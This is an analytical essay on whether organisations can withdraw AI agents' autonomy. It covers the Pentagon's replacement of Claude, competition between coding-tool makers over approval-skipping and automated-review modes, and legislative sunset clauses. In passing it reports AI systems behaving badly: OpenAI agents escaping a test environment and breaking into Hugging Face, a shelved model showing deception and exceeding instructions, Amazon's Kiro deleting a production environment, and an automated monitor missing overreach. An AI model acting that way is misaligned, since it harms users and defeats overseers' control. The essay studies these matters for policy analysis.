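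The disagreement affects any judgment of how hard the most deeply embedded part was to replace. If Michael is right, Palantir finished the largest rebuilding job well before the deadline, and the delays were elsewhere. If the BBC's sources are right, that job took about seven months. Michael expected the whole Pentagon to finish by the end of September, a month after the deadline, but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in early October.

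### Rival models took over the work

The military and its contractors seem to have looked for other AI suppliers rather than learning to work without AI. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February, OpenAI said it had made a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. After criticism from the public and its own staff, it added limits on surveillance to the agreement. The investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of the defence companies it backed had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and commanders were phoning small AI companies by April.

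On 31 August, the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI service for staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" and that operations were unaffected. The Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

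Sankar has a commercial interest in this account. He also said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's growth, and a painful replacement would have been bad publicity. His claim is about operations, so it could be true even if Palantir's engineers spent months rebuilding workflows and military staff lost a lot of time. A former defence official was gloomier, telling the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration would be painful.

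Opinions of the replacements also differed. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Another official at the same conference, who paid for Claude at home, said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes there. But this official was mostly complaining about the government's software, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence that the new models are worse than Claude.

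The military may have come to rely more on Maven while the model inside it was changing. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems the military used to analyse data. Each of those could have served as a fallback if the military had kept it working. One of the officials who spoke to Vincent in September had also told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn.

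Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work against four. By his figures, if the military went back to planning strikes without AI, it would need either many more planners or far fewer strikes. Sankar was describing his own company's product, and the true saving may be smaller, but even a tenth of it would be a much bigger obstacle to withdrawal than having to rebuild prompts for another model.

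The decision rule for the refund desk shows why an organisation might agree to replace an agent's model but refuse to withdraw the agent's autonomy. Suppose the retailer could replace the model for a one-time cost of $200,000, including rebuilding and testing, and keep the monthly benefit of $100,000. Withdrawing the agent's autonomy would mean paying the reversal cost of $1.2 million and losing the benefit, a total of $3.6 million over 24 months before counting any harm avoided. An observer who knows the retailer is willing to spend $200,000 therefore learns almost nothing about whether it would spend 18 times as much.

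This doesn't prove that the Pentagon is locked in to AI. Military leaders may think AI does the work well, and might choose it again if they were starting now. They never tried to return the whole role to people, so nobody found out whether they could. But the case is evidence against the stronger claim that an embedded AI system is impossible to remove. Anthropic's model was in the military's main targeting software during a war, and many of its users preferred it to the alternatives, but the Pentagon still removed it.

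### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order involved much less preparation. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That night, the company said it had taken both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic said the order did not specify the government's security concerns and called the matter a "misunderstanding".

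Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. Many had presumably been using an older Claude model or a rival's the week before, and could go back to it. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model to which Anthropic had tightly restricted access because it feared that people could misuse it for hacking. Customers with access to Mythos 5 may have had more trouble, since an ordinary substitute might not have done the same work.

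The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). These duties apply to the developer and don't limit how much a customer may let an agent do without approval, so a company that had been running agents on Fable 5 in June could run them with the same autonomy in July.

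The shutdown shows how quickly a developer can stop a model that runs on computers it controls. All the workflows that used Fable 5 lost access together, so Anthropic didn't have to find each one or persuade anyone to give the model up. A customer that removes a model from its own systems has to do that work for each workflow. But such a fast shutdown can disrupt customers, who in this case had no chance to test a substitute or finish work in progress. If the government had given the same order after two years of use, Anthropic could probably have carried it out just as fast, but customers would have been in a far worse position.

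### Did time in use make the difference?

Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year and took seven months to remove, while Fable 5 had been on the market for days and went offline in an evening. This fits Collingridge's account of technologies that grow harder to control. But the two cases don't establish that models become harder to remove as people use them for longer, because they differ in several other ways, any of which could explain why Claude took longer.

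| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the order | On classified networks since 2024 | Fable 5 on wide release for less than a week; tightly limited access to Mythos 5 |
| Notice | Six months | Hours |
| Legal force | A presidential order and two designations, one of which a court later struck down | Export controls |
| Who had to act | The military and its contractors | The developer |
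| Substitutes | Rival models that needed approval for classified use | For most Fable 5 customers, probably the model they had used the week before |
| Outcome | Rivals took over the work | Both models returned after Anthropic accepted conditions |

The length of notice may explain much of the gap in speed. An organisation with six months to do something will often take six months, and if Trump had demanded that Claude be gone by the weekend, the Pentagon might have managed it by accepting more disruption during a war. Amodei had discussed a smooth transition with the Pentagon and said it was a priority not to leave troops without important tools during combat, so the military had little reason to fear that its supplier would cut it off early. The seven months are therefore how long a fairly orderly replacement took, and a faster one may have been possible.

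The courts also affected the cases differently. The Pentagon's order was being challenged in court for most of the phase-out, so people who waited benefited. Anthropic complied with the export controls the same day, and the two sides settled the matter before any customer had to decide whether to make a permanent change.

A fairer comparison is between organisations that received the same order in the same week. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, expected minimal effects because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. J2's ten companies were already replacing Claude within days. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. The differences seem to depend more on how much each had built on Claude, and whether it had an alternative in place, than on how many months each had used it. However, Lockheed was making a forecast in the first week and had good reason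 to reassure the Pentagon. Some of the smaller companies may also have had no classified systems to recertify.

Time probably still matters, because the longer a system is in use, the more workflows people can build around it and the more older systems they can let lapse. But a company that kept a tested substitute could replace an agent in a week, even after three years of use. Another could build its whole refund desk around an agent in a month and then be unable to replace it. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to compare organisations that adopted the same system at different dates and then had to give it up with the same notice and substitutes.

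Few managers who want to withdraw an agent's autonomy will have as much power as Michael did. He had an order from the president, staff who feared for their careers, and contractors who could lose their military business. He was also asking people to change models while keeping the work automated, whereas the retailer's manager would be asking staff to take the work back. But a retailer needs no security clearance for its software, and a refund desk can be slow for a week without causing deaths. Those advantages would shorten the technical work but would not help bring back the approvers.

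## Does competition stop a company from reducing its product's autonomy?

Rival suppliers took over Anthropic's Pentagon work after Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude. A company that sells agents to ordinary customers faces a milder form of the same risk. If it starts requiring more human approvals, customers who find them tedious can switch to a rival that requires fewer.

### A two-company game

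Suppose two companies sell competing agents, and each starts with 50 points of market value. Each company either restricts its agent, so that a person approves every consequential action, or makes it autonomous. If only one agent is autonomous, its maker takes 10 points from the other company. Making an agent autonomous also costs its maker 4 points in expected harm, such as compensation for customers whose data the agent deletes. In the table, Company A's result comes first.

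| | B restricts | B chooses autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| A chooses autonomy | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

If B restricts its agent, A gets 56 points from autonomy and 50 from restriction. If B chooses autonomy, A gets 46 from autonomy and 40 from restriction. A therefore does better with autonomy whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose autonomy and get 46 each, although they would each get 50 if both restricted their agents.

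Autonomy is worth 10 points of business to each company, because it either wins 10 from a restricted rival or avoids losing 10 to an autonomous one. Restriction becomes the better choice once a company's own expected cost from autonomy exceeds 10. Liability law could raise the cost above that level by making companies pay for harm that now falls on other people. Suppose each autonomous agent does 12 points of harm, of which its maker pays for 4. If the law made the maker pay for all 12, A would get 48 from autonomy and 50 from restriction against a restricted rival, and 38 from autonomy and 40 from restriction against an autonomous one. Both companies would then restrict their agents.

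A weaker law might increase victims' compensation without reducing the harm agents do. If makers had to pay 9 of the 12 points, both would still choose autonomy and would get 41 each. A law that covered only A would lead A to restrict its agent and lose 10 points to B, so liability works poorly when the law doesn't cover a rival.

The game also assumes that autonomy only moves customers from one company to the other. If autonomous agents were useful enough that customers spent an extra 5 points on each company's agent, both companies would get 51 when both offered autonomy, and neither would wish they had both restricted their agents. Some customers may also prefer a restricted agent, in which case the 10 points would go to the company that offered one.

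### How a race becomes a ratchet

With the same numbers, rivals would match increases in autonomy but not reductions, a pattern called a competitive ratchet. If both agents start restricted and A makes its agent autonomous, B drops to 40 points and can get back to 46 by doing the same. If both agents start autonomous and A restricts its agent, B rises from 46 to 56, and copying A would cut that to 50.

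Switching costs can make removing a feature more expensive for a company than adding it late. Suppose a customer values unsupervised work at $100 a month, and moving to a rival's agent would cost the customer $500. If A adds the feature three months after the rival, waiting costs the customer $300, so the customer stays. If A removes the feature for good, the customer's loss from staying exceeds $500 after five months, so the customer leaves. Restoring the feature later would not bring the customer back, because both products would then have it and returning would cost another $500. The same customer would stay through a removal they expected to last less than five months, so a company can reduce autonomy for a short time at little risk if customers believe it will be short.

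Rapid matching could also discourage either company from increasing autonomy first. If B takes three months to catch up, A gains 6 points for one quarter but then gets 46 instead of 50 in every later quarter, so it is worse off overall within three quarters. Two patient companies might therefore both hold back. But if switching costs let A permanently keep more than 4 of the 10 points, A remains better off for having moved first. Holding back is also harder with a dozen companies, since any one of them can move first.

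### The record in coding tools

Makers of coding agents have been adding ways to skip approvals since at least early 2025. The first settings let an agent act without asking. Later ones have a second AI system approve the agent's actions.

| Date | Product | What its maker added |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2025 | Cursor | "YOLO mode", which ran commands without asking |
| By April 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A setting that skips permission checks |
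| April 2025 | Codex command-line tool (OpenAI) | A "full auto" setting, at launch |
| By June 2025 | GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | An experimental setting that approves actions automatically |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI (Google) | A YOLO mode, at launch |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | A preview of auto mode, with an automated check on risky actions |
| April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions |

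These settings differ in how much they allow. According to OpenAI's documentation, full auto let Codex edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but Codex still needed the user's approval to change files elsewhere or use the network.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented auto mode as a compromise between approving every action and skipping all checks. About a month later, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described a similar compromise at OpenAI. Codex users had previously chosen between frequent approvals and full access with little oversight. With Auto-review, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

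The dates are consistent with a race, but also with two companies solving the same problem independently. Both had users who were tired of approving actions and models that could do some of the checking. OpenAI may well have started before Anthropic's announcement, since a month is a short time to build and test such a feature. Internal messages showing that one company hurried because of the other would be much better evidence of a race.

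Anthropic also had a reason other than competition to expand auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in early tests, the automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks and "arguably a regression" for people who approved each action carefully. But by the time it made auto mode the default in August, it had found that its human testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

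### Microsoft's answer to Claude Cowork

Microsoft's response to Claude Cowork is better evidence that companies match their competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 for office workers who don't program, as an agent that can read and change files on their computers. Orosz (2026) writes in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that Anthropic built Cowork in 10 days and that he understands it set off a "code red" in Microsoft's Office division.

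On 9 March, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork. It took the name from Anthropic's Claude Cowork and, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026), built the product partly on Anthropic's technology. Microsoft's shares had fallen by more than 14% since Claude Cowork appeared, Fortune (2026) reported. Orosz puts Microsoft's response time at two to three months, but that is the time to a first version, which only a limited set of customers could use (VentureBeat, *Microsoft announces Copilot Cowork with help from Anthropic*). Microsoft released the product generally on 16 June, five months after Claude Cowork's debut, and its *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) compared the cost of using the two products.

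Microsoft clearly wanted an agent for long, multistep tasks because a rival had one. It is less clear that the rivalry led Microsoft to ask users for fewer approvals than it otherwise would have. Anthropic's position was also not much like Company A's, because Anthropic supplied technology to Microsoft, which was copying it, and could make money from both products.

### Has anyone taken such a mode away?

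None of the five makers of coding tools seems to have gone back to offering manual approval alone. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it removed Codex's full-auto option, which it had long been telling users to stop using. But the same release made it easier to avoid manual approvals another way, by adding a single option that turns on automatic review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Users had previously needed to get three settings right, and if they missed one, Codex fell back to human approval. Anthropic kept its older mode that bypasses permissions, which its documentation lists alongside auto mode.

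This is what the ratchet predicts, but companies would also keep these modes if the modes worked well and customers liked them. No maker has tried removing them completely, so any estimate of how many customers would leave is a guess.

A company can also reduce autonomy without removing a feature. Anthropic lets a customer's administrators disable auto mode for their staff. Competition may therefore raise the maximum autonomy a product offers without raising the amount a cautious customer uses. A company worried about auto mode could make manual approval the default again and keep auto mode as an option. It would probably lose few customers, because anyone who objected could switch back in seconds. But this would reduce risk less than removing auto mode would, since the people who switched back might be the ones taking the most risk.

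### What the safety frameworks promise about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The frameworks mainly cover when to train or release a model, and a company could fully comply with one while letting its coding agent act without ever asking for approval. But both frameworks also describe what the company might do if rivals took fewer precautions.

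Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July version (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to unilaterally. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons.

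Anthropic makes two firmer promises about highly capable models, and both depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can make the case too. In the two-company game, A loses no customers by restricting its product in these situations, because B either has nothing to sell or is restricting its product too. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards, though it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover.

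PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A footnote in the 2024 version of the company's policy, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, had already said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

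Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. However, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that such a release had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes this flexibility as a sign of competitive pressure.

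Conditional promises could in principle solve the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B each promise to restrict autonomy as long as the other does, and each can check, both can stay at 50. But checking is hard, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. OpenAI's condition about staying more protective would slow a race to weaken safeguards, but a company could still weaken its own in many small steps as a careless rival does the same.

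*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would break. That seems right, although the old promise might have influenced Anthropic's behaviour somewhat before the company broke it. Anthropic says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would pause alone while others continued.

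### OpenAI holds back

OpenAI has since slowed down without waiting for anyone else. In July 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work one job at a time. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

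This was a withdrawal of autonomy, and it caused delays and took computing power. New monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. But these agents worked inside OpenAI's own research, so no customer lost a feature. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's clause about rivals may change.

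Competition does not always stop a company from holding back a more autonomous product. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

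The cancellation is weaker evidence about the ratchet, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI did not have to take anything away. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product. In the game, its maker's expected loss might have been well above 10 points, in which case restricting the model would also have been in the company's own interest.

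### Amazon and other companies that use agents

Amazon required more human approval for work its staff were already doing with AI. In March 2026, after a series of outages at its online shop, it told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report that Orosz quotes. A briefing note had listed such changes among the factors behind a "trend of incidents".

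Amazon disputes that AI was to blame, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems had allowed to spread. But *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CNBC found the reference to AI had disappeared from the note before the meeting. Amazon also blamed user error for an earlier incident, in December, when engineers at its cloud business let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, and customers lost access to a cost calculator for 13 hours.

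Whatever caused the outages, Amazon could tighten its review without giving shoppers a reason to leave. Shoppers can't see who approved a change to the website, but they notice when the site stops working, so competition may even have pushed Amazon towards more checking. A company that sells agents is in a different position, because its customers deal with every approval themselves. Amazon also sells an agent, Kiro, but its new rule applied to its own engineers, not to Kiro's customers.

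The rule could also weaken in practice. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing the code, and a senior engineer with a long queue of changes might do the same. Elsewhere, managers have been pushing engineers to use AI more. A manager at Meta told Orosz that the company now considers each engineer's AI use when judging performance, so an engineer with little impact and low AI use stands out as a poor performer. Nolan attributes some of this pressure to executives who have heard about the productivity of AI companies and fear missing out.

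Many other businesses are restricting what their agents can do and which systems they can reach, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The article cites a survey of 500 large organisations by Infosys and HfS Research in which almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

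The survey came out before the Hugging Face break-in in July, so it can't show how companies reacted to it. It also describes companies that had not yet granted much autonomy, and withholding autonomy is far easier than withdrawing it. But the survey undermines the game's assumption that the more autonomous product wins customers. If most large buyers want agents that ask before acting, a maker that restricts its agent might attract customers such as banks, even if it loses hobbyists.

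### From companies to whole economies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument about competition from companies to economies, governments and culture. It argues that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people, for example as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of what people contribute, the systems need people less, and people lose influence. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses ground to its rivals, and a government that limits AI risks falling behind other countries.

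The pressures also reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, and a government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people's eventual loss of influence could be permanent.

Their argument makes withdrawal look harder for a whole economy or country than for a single company. Klarna could recruit support staff again because many people still did that kind of work. If every company had handed its support desk to AI agents ten years earlier, few experienced people would be left to hire. Liability is also harder to use between countries. A court can make two companies in the same country pay for the harm they cause, but two competing countries would need a treaty, and each would have to trust the other to keep it.

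A serious objection is that people can control things without doing the work. Shareholders own companies they have never visited, and pensioners vote after they stop earning. If agents reliably did what their owners and users wanted, people could hand over nearly all their work and still decide what happened. They could also ask their agents to warn them when they were losing influence, and to help them agree on limits that no country would adopt alone. On this view, competition matters much less than the danger that agents don't follow instructions or that a few people own most of the agents.

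This works better for people who own a lot than for people whose main bargaining power is their labour. Shareholders and pensioners also depend on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to become less responsive as they need people less. They support this with argument and historical comparison, but nobody has yet measured how quickly a government becomes less responsive to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

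## Have expiry dates in law ended what they were meant to end?

An AI agent usually keeps its autonomy until someone decides to take it away, and reliance on the agent, software that depends on it and competition all discourage that decision. A sunset clause reverses the default by ending a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Utah now puts end dates on some of its permissions for AI, but legislatures have used them for much longer on surveillance powers, taxes, gun laws and whole government agencies.

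### What an expiry date changes

In the United States, a permanent law normally stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president agree to repeal it. A sunset clause matters when they disagree, because the law then normally expires unless they agree to renew it.

| What the House, Senate and president want | Permanent law | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| All want to keep it | Continues | Continues |
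| They disagree | Continues | Ends |
| All want to end it | Ends | Ends |

Supporters of a temporary law have to win a majority again at each deadline, and anyone whose vote they need can ask for changes in return. A sunset clause can therefore lead to changes in a law without ending it.

An expiry date doesn't reduce the cost of going back, so if that cost was why the retailer kept a bad agent, it would renew the grant when the date came. The date would help more if the retailer had kept the agent because nobody had checked it.

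People also act on what they expect to happen at the deadline. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats the expectation of renewal as being as important as renewal itself. If companies assume Congress will renew a law, they plan as though it were permanent, and their plans then become a reason to renew it.

Some sunset clauses only set an expiry date, so legislators can reach it without having studied how the law has worked. Others also require a review before that date, as several US states have done for decades.

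### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado created the first state sunset process in 1976 and Texas the second in 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* Another 34 states have since adopted some form of it, although several have repealed or suspended theirs.

Texas law sets a date on which an agency will cease to exist, typically 12 years after its last renewal. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, ten of whose 12 members are legislators, then investigate the agency and publish a report. They begin by asking whether the state still needs the agency, and their checklist now includes whether it uses AI and how it oversees that use. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on its recommendations. The agency survives only if the Legislature then passes a bill to continue it. An agency that is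 not continued gets up to a year to wind up its business.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 603 reviews of agencies and programs since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs (equal to 7% of the reviews) and consolidated 54 or transferred their work (9%). The commission doesn't give a total for agencies continued. Subtraction leaves 507 reviews (84%), but this is only a rough guide because the commission has reviewed some agencies more than once and the Legislature can't use the process to abolish certain bodies, such as river authorities.

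Results for a single year look similar. Texas reviewed 34 agencies and other entities for its 2005 session. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 79th Legislature* (2005) reports that the Legislature continued 21, abolished two, and abolished four others but transferred their work. The Legislature gave the education and alcohol agencies only two more years so that the commission could keep studying them.

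Even abolishing an agency may not end what it does. In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued the Texas Lottery Commission, and the commission ceased to exist that September. But Texas still has a lottery, because a separate law moved it to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. The change resembles the Pentagon's replacement of Claude. The lottery now has its own expiry date, in 2029.

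The reviews have led to a lot more change than the abolitions alone. Since 2001, legislators have passed about 80% of the commission's recommendations for changes in the law. In the two sessions before 2025, Texas eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 businesses and people, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. It did this through laws that followed from the reviews, so the expiry date helped mainly by getting legislators to consider those laws. The commission is reporting its own success, but it is easy to check that the licences no longer exist.

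### Section 702 after its 2026 deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant.

Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and set a new date each time it renewed the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). It amended the law mainly when renewing it. In 2024, Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target and tightened the rules for FBI searches. But it also required more kinds of companies to cooperate and let the agencies collect information about drug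 trafficking.

FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI already had internal approval procedures before Congress wrote them into law, so the 2024 renewal probably caused only part of the drop.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Republican defections defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, Michigan Public (2026) reported. After a scramble in the House that ran past midnight, Congress passed an extension to 30 April, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026). House leaders then secured House approval for a three-year renewal by attaching an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, but the Senate's Republican leader said the ban had no chance of passing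 there. CyberScoop described the repeated delays over Section 702 as a "perennial ritual". Hours before the new deadline, Congress extended the law for another 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favour.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to extend it while Pulte was due to take over. On 11 June, the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702's automatic repeal took effect the next day.

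The surveillance continued, however. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) interprets the law to mean that existing court orders last until their own expiry dates, and that companies must still obey them and are still protected from lawsuits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) says this lets the agencies continue until 17 March 2027.

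Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. But the Congressional Research Service points to a close precedent from 2008, when the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier law that had expired.

If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so individual orders are not a practical substitute for the whole program. Shortly before the repeal, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order filling the gap.

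In November, the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore Section 702. Some supporters wanted to add it to the annual defence bill before Democratic majorities took over both chambers. Himes, though a Democrat, also wanted to act before then because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). The expiry date had repealed the law nearly six months earlier, but it had not ended any of the surveillance.

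### The 2017 tax cuts

In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate permanently but set its cuts in individual income tax to expire at the end of 2025. The expiry date was mostly a way around the Senate's budget rules. A tax bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, only if it doesn't add to deficits beyond the years the budget covers. Because the individual cuts were temporary, they weren't counted as adding to those later deficits.

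In July 2025, Republicans made most of the individual tax cuts permanent in a large budget bill, which passed the Senate on the vice-president's casting vote. If the cuts had expired, most households would have owed more tax for 2026. Many Democrats who opposed the bill still wanted to keep the cuts for everyone except high earners.

Most of the people who wrote the expiry date into the law never wanted the tax cuts to end, so it would be wrong to count this as a failed sunset clause. They correctly expected a future Congress to find it very hard to raise so many people's taxes at once.

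### Two laws that Congress let lapse

In 1994, Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep those they already owned. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban by adding it to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, which wanted that protection but not the ban, turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. The ban expired in September. A year later, Congress passed the protection from lawsuits without renewing the ban.

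The end of the weapons ban is weak evidence about withdrawing autonomy, because the ban was a restriction and its expiry gave gun makers back something they wanted. People who use a permission, such as autonomy for an AI system, lose something when it expires, so they have more reason to fight for renewal.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act is a closer comparison. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it let the FBI obtain court orders for business records in terrorism and spying investigations. The government also used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress renewed the section several times. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* notes that the 2006 renewal of the Patriot Act added privacy protections. In 2015, Section 215 lapsed for about a day before Congress renewed it but ended the bulk collection.

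Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired in March 2020. Both chambers of Congress passed bills to renew it, but the versions differed, Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the vote. By then the National Security Agency had shut down the smaller phone-records program that replaced bulk collection, and the FBI was obtaining fewer than 100 other orders a year under the section. The FBI could keep using it for investigations already under way. For new ones it had subpoenas, a narrower version of the law from before 2001, and national security letters, which it could use to demand certain records without a judge's approval.

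### Why some laws survived their deadlines

The outcomes of four famous laws can't establish how often Congress lets a law expire, though they can suggest why some measures survive. The Texas counts are more systematic, but they cover only one state's agencies.

| | Section 702 | 2017 individual tax cuts | Weapons ban | Section 215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had organised around it | Intelligence agencies, which used it every day | Most households and many small businesses | Gun makers, who had changed their products to comply but didn't need the ban | A limited number of investigators |
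| Who would bear the cost of a lapse | The agencies and anyone endangered by missed intelligence | Most taxpayers | Possible victims of shootings, whom nobody could identify beforehand | Mainly the FBI |
| Substitute | Individual court orders, for a fraction of the targets | None that would spare most taxpayers | Bans in a few states | Other ways to demand records |
| Bundled with | A digital-currency ban in April 2026; possibly the defence bill later | A large budget bill | Protection for gun makers | Other changes to surveillance law |
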